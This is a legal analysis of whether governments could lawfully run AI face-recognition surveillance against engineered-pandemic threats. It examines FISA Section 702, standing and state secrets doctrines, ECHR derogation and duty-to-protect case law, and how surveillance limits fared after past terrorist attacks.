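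The justices said that Congress could set different standards for domestic security surveillance than for surveillance of ordinary crime, though they still expected a judge to approve it beforehand. They did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to watch foreign powers and their agents. Several appeal courts later recognised an exception to the warrant requirement for foreign intelligence.

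Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, is the best-known programme of this kind. It lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year, but does not approve each target. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

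Agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect messages that their targets send to Americans. The FBI can then search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. By its own count, it made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

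Agron Hasbajrami's case tested these searches. Police arrested him in 2011 as he tried to leave for Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government admitted only after his sentencing that some of the evidence came from Section 702. The Second Circuit held that agencies may collect an American's messages to a foreign target without a warrant. But it treated a later search of those messages for the American's data as a separate event that must also be reasonable, because the programme had come to look "more like a dragnet".

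The trial court then became the first to rule that such searches normally need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The judge accepted that there is an exception for foreign intelligence but found that it did not apply, because the searches took place over many months and the government could not explain why seeking a warrant would have hindered it. Hasbajrami still lost because the agents had followed court-approved procedures. His second appeal was pending in March 2026.

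The opposing view is that the government does not need permission to read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the searches to an FBI agent obtaining a suspect's tax return from the tax authorities, and notes that the special court has ruled four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The comparison is imperfect because people send their tax returns to the government, while an American who emails a foreigner does not intend the government to receive the message.

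Congress had to renew Section 702 by 20 April 2026. After a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal failed, it extended the section to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill would have required the FBI to write a statement for searches about Americans. It would not have required a warrant. The Senate declined to take up the bill, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the next day Congress passed a further extension of 45 days.

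Section 702 lapsed when that extension ran out on 12 June. Surveillance continued because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Some members of Congress want to revive the section before the new Congress meets by attaching it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

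Section 702 would help only a little in the test case. It covers communications, not faces, and its targets must be foreigners abroad. Agencies could use it to find an American who asked a foreign target for help with a pathogen, but not one who worked alone. If it expires for good, agencies will generally need an individual order and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. From 2004 to 2020, FISA had a "lone wolf" rule for terrorists with no known link to a foreign power, but it too applied only to foreigners.

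The argument over searches matters more. Under the special court's view, a government that had lawfully filmed everyone could claim that it needed no further justification to search the recordings, whereas under the Second Circuit's view, each search for an American would have to be reasonable in itself. The government already argues that it often searches for Americans at an early stage, when it may not have probable cause, which is also the situation in the test case.

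### Why people may be unable to enforce their rights

Federal courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, meaning a person who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 because they often spoke to people whom the government was likely to target. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would intercept their communications. The money they had spent on avoiding interception did not count as an injury, because they had chosen to spend it. The European Court of Human Rights requires less proof from people who complain about secret surveillance.

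The majority said its ruling did not put the programme beyond challenge, partly because the government must tell defendants when it uses such evidence against them. Hasbajrami's case shows how weak that safeguard can be, since he found out only after he had pleaded guilty and been sentenced.

If the cameras in the test case were visible and the government admitted what they did, anyone who walked past them could probably sue, as drivers did in Norfolk. A secret system would be much harder to challenge. If the government installed the cameras openly but described them as ordinary CCTV, a person who only suspected that they used face recognition might lack standing to sue under *Clapper*.

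The state secrets privilege can also block lawsuits. It lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because they cannot decide it fairly without that evidence. For this reason, the Fourth Circuit rejected a lawsuit in 2021 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, even though the government had publicly acknowledged the interception programme that Wikimedia was challenging. In the test case, the government could admit that the cameras exist but refuse to reveal how the AI chooses whom to flag, arguing that plotters would learn how to avoid it. People might then be able to challenge the scanning but not the alerts.

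A defendant who wins a constitutional challenge may gain little, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith. Timothy Carpenter's conviction and 116-year sentence stood despite his victory in the Supreme Court. In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, Lopez (2026) expects the same outcome for Chatrie.

Lopez also thinks that excluding evidence gives judges a distorted view of surveillance. Judges see the defendant a search incriminated but not the many people it found nothing against, and they know that a ruling for privacy may free a criminal. Google had less reason to be lenient and objected to 3,000 location warrants that judges had signed. The police did not pursue 2,500 of those requests.

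Excluding evidence would do even less for people in the test case. Almost everyone the software flagged would be innocent and never face trial, so there would be no evidence to exclude. The threat of losing evidence also would not deter a government that mainly wanted to stop an attack, since officers could seize the pathogen even if prosecutors could never use it in court. The people flagged could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue individual federal officers, and local officers are usually immune unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

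## Would an emergency or a duty to protect life lift these limits?

A government that feared an attack with an engineered virus could argue that an emergency suspends the limits on surveillance, or that its duty to protect its population overrides them. If both arguments failed, it could try to change the law.

### Suspending the Convention

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to derogate, which means formally suspending some of its obligations. It sets three conditions:

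1. The state must face war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation".
2. Its measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires.
3. They must be consistent with its other obligations under international law.

The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, and when it has stopped. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery or the rule against punishment without law, and it may suspend the right to life only for deaths from lawful acts of war. Article 8, which protects private life, is not among these protections, so a state can suspend it.

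According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), judges consider a derogation only if the measure would otherwise breach the Convention. The main purpose of the notice of derogation is to make the derogation public, so a government could hardly use Article 15 to justify a system whose existence it was hiding.

A derogation also affects only the Convention. Neither the AI Act nor the EU Charter has a similar clause, so an EU country that derogated would still have to obey both.

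### What judges accept as an emergency

The Irish government interned Gerard Lawless, a suspected IRA member, without trial in July 1957. It released him that December after he promised not to take part in illegal activities, as the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* recounts. In *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The judges accepted that Ireland faced one, partly because a secret army was operating on its territory. They also accepted that internment was strictly required.

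Judges usually defer to governments on whether an emergency exists, but not always. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before the European Court of Human Rights did, rejected the Greek military junta's claim that it faced one. The Commission said that the danger must be actual or imminent and normal measures plainly inadequate. In 2021 the court rejected Armenia's claim that demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

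The leading case on future threats is *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the government to detain indefinitely, without charge, foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. The detainees argued that there was no emergency, because no attack was imminent and the threat was not temporary. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted by eight to one that an emergency existed. The dissenter, Lord Hoffmann, thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community".

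The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the majority. It held that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike" and that the British authorities could reasonably call an attack imminent if it might come without warning at any time. It added that it had never required an emergency to be temporary and that the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for years.

Both courts still ruled against the detention scheme. It applied only to foreigners, although the evidence showed that British citizens also posed a threat, so it discriminated without solving the problem.

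France derogated after gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. Its parliament extended the state of emergency six times, until 1 November 2017, and five more attacks killed 92 people during that time. Courthouse News reports that police could search suspects' homes without a warrant, ban demonstrations and impose house arrest. In *Pagerie v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a 13-month residence restriction on a radicalised Islamist. It noted that French courts had reviewed the restriction effectively and that the authorities had regularly reconsidered the need for it.

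The court was stricter when France used the same powers against environmental protesters. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the interior minister had confined two brothers, Cédric and Joël, to their towns during a climate summit. They had to report to the police three times a day and stay at home at night. The court upheld the order against Cédric under the ordinary rules on freedom of movement, because there was evidence that he had taken part in a violent attack on a nuclear-waste agency's premises. It did not uphold the order against Joël, who had helped to organise a protest camp and attended planning meetings, because there was no such evidence against him.

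The derogation did not justify Joël's order. France had told the Council of Europe that the derogation's aim was to prevent further terrorist attacks, and the judges held that a derogation covers only measures with a sufficiently strong link to its stated aim. So a government that derogated to stop an engineered pandemic could not rely on that derogation to use the same cameras against thieves or protesters.

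### Can a permanent risk be an emergency?

*A. and Others* gives governments some support for declaring an emergency. The judges accepted that one existed before al-Qaeda had attacked Britain, set no limit on how long it could last and left governments wide discretion. An engineered pandemic might even meet Lord Hoffmann's stricter test, since it could threaten the existence of a civil community.

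Whenever the court has accepted an emergency, the government could point to an identifiable enemy or event, such as the IRA, al-Qaeda or the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. Judges assess the threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated. The government in the test case has no such facts, and a permanent risk is hard to call an exceptional situation.

The court's factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as "temporary, limited and supervised". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a parallel UN treaty, also says such measures must be exceptional and temporary. Opponents could cite that treaty under the third condition, though the Strasbourg judges gave the point little weight in *A. and Others*.

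Even if a court accepted that there was an emergency, the government would have to show that the emergency strictly required the surveillance. Judges ask whether ordinary laws would be enough, whether there are safeguards against abuse and whether the state keeps reviewing the need for its measures. They also apply the test more strictly as the danger subsides. A government that had not tried tighter control of laboratories and DNA suppliers would struggle to show that such control was plainly inadequate.

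A derogation would be much easier to defend during an attack. If someone had released a virus in two cities and threatened to release more, this would almost certainly be an emergency, and a court might accept several weeks of face matching across both cities to find the attacker. The court would have far less reason to accept continued face matching after the arrest.

Greene (2020) argued during the Covid-19 pandemic that states should use Article 15 for lockdowns, because otherwise exceptional powers may become normal. The same argument applies to surveillance. If judges stretched Article 8 to allow mass face matching in a crisis, governments could cite the ruling after the crisis ended, whereas a derogation at least marks the measure as exceptional.

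### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the Convention requires states to protect people's lives, including from other people. A supporter of the test case could argue that a state breaches this duty if it could prevent mass murder by watching everyone but refuses to.

The main precedent is *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in March 1988 shot him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop the teacher. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers.

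The judges found no breach, because the police had never had enough evidence of such a risk. They said the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and that police must respect other rights, including the right to private life, while carrying it out. They also refused to criticise the police for not searching or arresting the teacher when officers reasonably believed they lacked the necessary suspicion. Police must therefore fulfil the duty to protect life within the limits on their powers.

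*Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) extended the duty to a large group of potential victims. On 1 September 2004, more than 30 terrorists took over a school in Beslan during a celebration attended by over 1,000 people, and 331 people died as a result of the siege. The authorities had known for at least several days that terrorists planned to attack a school or similar institution in the area on that date. Even so, the attackers drove at least 35 kilometres and met only one police officer on the way. The one officer guarding the celebration was unarmed, and nobody had warned the school.

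The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had breached Article 2 by failing to take adequate preventive measures, even though the authorities did not know which school the terrorists would attack. Strasbourg Observers (2017) calls this finding particularly novel for an attack of that scale.

*Tagayeva* strengthens a government's case for acting when it has a warning. If an informant reported that a group would release a virus at an unknown station next week, the state would have to act, and a short face search for known members might be one reasonable option. But the Russian authorities knew the date, the area and the type of target, while the government in the test case knows none of these. The judges also left the choice of tactics to the authorities, and criticised failures in guarding, road checks, warnings and coordination.

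### A duty to act against diffuse risks

Other cases require states to regulate dangers before any specific warning. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 2 and held that states must license, supervise and control dangerous activities. This reasoning would apply well to laboratories that handle lethal viruses.

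A supporter of broader surveillance might prefer to cite *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older women complained about Switzerland's climate policy. The Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had breached Article 8, partly because it had not properly quantified its limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The harm was diffuse, lay mostly in the future and affected the whole population, so the case suggests that a state may have to act even when there is no identified victim or immediate attack.

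The analogy with engineered pandemics has several weaknesses. The judges relied on a strong scientific consensus about the causes and effects of climate change, but there is no comparable consensus on how likely a lone attacker is to cause a pandemic. The judges also stressed that climate cases differ from others. They gave states much more freedom over how to reduce emissions than over whether to set adequate targets. A similar duty to prevent engineered pandemics might require a serious plan, but a state could choose laboratory inspections, DNA screening and vaccines over cameras.

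The duty may still help a government defend surveillance it has chosen to carry out, because it confirms that saving lives is a very strong aim. But the surveillance must still pass the other tests. In *A. and Others*, Britain argued that the right to liberty should be balanced against the state's interest in protecting the population from terrorism. The judges rejected this because Article 5 lists all the permitted grounds for detention. A state therefore could not detain people just because software had flagged them as possibly dangerous, unless it had validly derogated from Article 5.

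The judges acknowledged that Britain had a duty to protect its population, which affected the remedy but did not change the verdict. They awarded the detainees much less compensation than usual, partly because Britain had adopted the scheme in good faith, as ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) explains.

### Emergencies and the duty to protect in the United States

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. It allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion, but the Fourth Amendment has no similar exception.

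US judges allow police to search without a warrant in "exigent circumstances", when someone could die, a suspect could escape or evidence could be destroyed before police get one. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), officers in Utah entered a house after they looked through a window and saw someone punch a man, who then spat blood. The Supreme Court held that they did not need a warrant.

The emergency exception to the warrant requirement lasts only as long as the emergency. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police searched a flat for four days without a warrant after someone shot an officer there. The Supreme Court held that the seriousness of the crime did not excuse the lack of a warrant, since nobody in the flat still needed help and no evidence seemed likely to disappear. It said a warrantless search must be "strictly circumscribed by the exigencies which justify its initiation". On this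 reasoning, the exception could cover an urgent search for a man carrying a stolen virus, but not permanent tracking of everyone in case such a man exists.

Where no emergency clause allows rights to be suspended, judges may instead side with the government in a crisis by weakening the ordinary rules. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a military order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the Second World War. The Court did not disown the decision until 2018.

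American constitutional law also gives much less support to the argument that the state must watch people to protect them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had recorded signs that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the state had not violated the Constitution. The due process clause limits what the state may do to people and does not generally require it to protect them from each other. There are exceptions, such as for prisoners, but none would oblige the government to run the test case.

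### Changing the law or leaving it

If the law forbade the surveillance, a government could try to change it. The difficulty varies greatly:

| Limit | How to change it | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A majority in the European Parliament, plus 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population | Leave the EU, normally after two years' notice |
| EU Charter | In practice, agreement and ratification by every member state | Leave the EU |
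| European Convention | Ratification by all 46 parties | Derogate, or leave on six months' notice |
| German Basic Law | Two thirds of both houses, but no amendment may affect its core principles | Adopt a new constitution |
| Fourth Amendment | Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states | None, though five justices can reinterpret it |

The AI Act is the easiest of these to amend, as the 2026 Omnibus showed. But one government cannot amend it alone, and removing the ban on live face recognition would leave the Charter, the Convention and national constitutions in place.

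For a single government, leaving the Convention is quicker. Facing suspension from the Council of Europe, Greece's junta announced in 1969 that it would leave, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after the junta fell. The United Kingdom, which is already outside the EU, has the fewest obstacles. Its government could leave the Convention, and Parliament could repeal the Human Rights Act and authorise the test case by a simple majority.

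### Would one attack sweep the limits away?

Current legal limits may matter little after a mass-casualty attack, because frightened voters would probably demand surveillance and politicians would probably provide it. Lawmakers have acted quickly after past attacks. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. EU legislators had been arguing about airline passenger data since 2011 and passed the directive in April 2016, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels.

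What happened to the new measures afterwards is less one-sided:

| Measure | Prompted by | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US Total Information Awareness programme | Attacks of 2001 | Congress cut off its funding in 2003 |
| US bulk collection of phone records | Attacks of 2001 | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| British detention of foreign suspects | Attacks of 2001 | The House of Lords ruled against it in 2004, and Parliament repealed it in 2005 |
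| German data screening | Attacks of 2001 | The Constitutional Court restricted it in 2006 |
| German power to shoot down hijacked airliners | Attacks of 2001 | The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006 |
| EU data retention directive | Bombings in Madrid and London, 2004–05 | The Court of Justice declared it invalid in 2014 |
| French emergency powers | Attacks of 2015 | They lapsed in 2017, but milder versions became permanent |
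| EU passenger data directive | Attacks of 2015–16 | The Court of Justice narrowed it in 2022 |

Total Information Awareness is the closest of these to the test case. The US defence department wanted to search huge quantities of personal data for signs of terrorist planning, and a related project studied how to recognise people at a distance by their faces and gait. Congress stopped funding it two years after the September 11 attacks, but allowed some of the tools to continue in secret for foreign intelligence.

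The German ruling on airliners is also relevant because the government had argued that it should be able to sacrifice the passengers to save a larger number of people on the ground. The judges held that killing innocent passengers for this purpose would violate their human dignity.

Constitutions proved harder to change than ordinary laws. In France, President Hollande proposed writing the state of emergency into the constitution and stripping convicted terrorists of their nationality, but abandoned the plan in March 2016 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text.

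The limits therefore did not disappear, but they often took effect late. The bulk collection of American phone records lasted about 14 years, and a federal oversight board found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The EU's data retention directive lasted eight years. In France, a law of October 2017 wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law with more safeguards, including powers to search houses and restrict individuals' movements. Parliament made these powers permanent in 2021.

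These attacks were also far smaller than the ones Bostrom fears. The September 2001 attacks killed about 3,000 people. An attack that killed millions might overwhelm courts and parliaments as no earlier attack did, so the record gives only weak reassurance about that case.

### Writing the limits in advance

The opposite conclusion is that democracies should decide on their limits before an attack, because politicians in a crisis tend to use whatever powers and proposals already exist. On the night of the Paris attacks, France relied on an emergency law from 1955. It let the minister confine people who seemed to threaten public order, even if they had no link to terrorism, and so it was also used against climate protesters. A narrower law might have prevented this.

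In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for two months, but that renewals would need 60%, then 70% and finally 80%. A minority could then end an emergency that had become routine. A surveillance law could use the same rule, limit the cameras to one named threat, and require officials to delete the records when the powers expire.

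One objection is that preparing the power makes its use more likely. Bostrom's warning about "turnkey totalitarianism" applies here, because a government intent on abusing an existing camera network might ignore its safeguards. A legislature could reduce this danger by writing the limits now without building the cameras, but the law would then be of little use against an attack with only a few days' warning.
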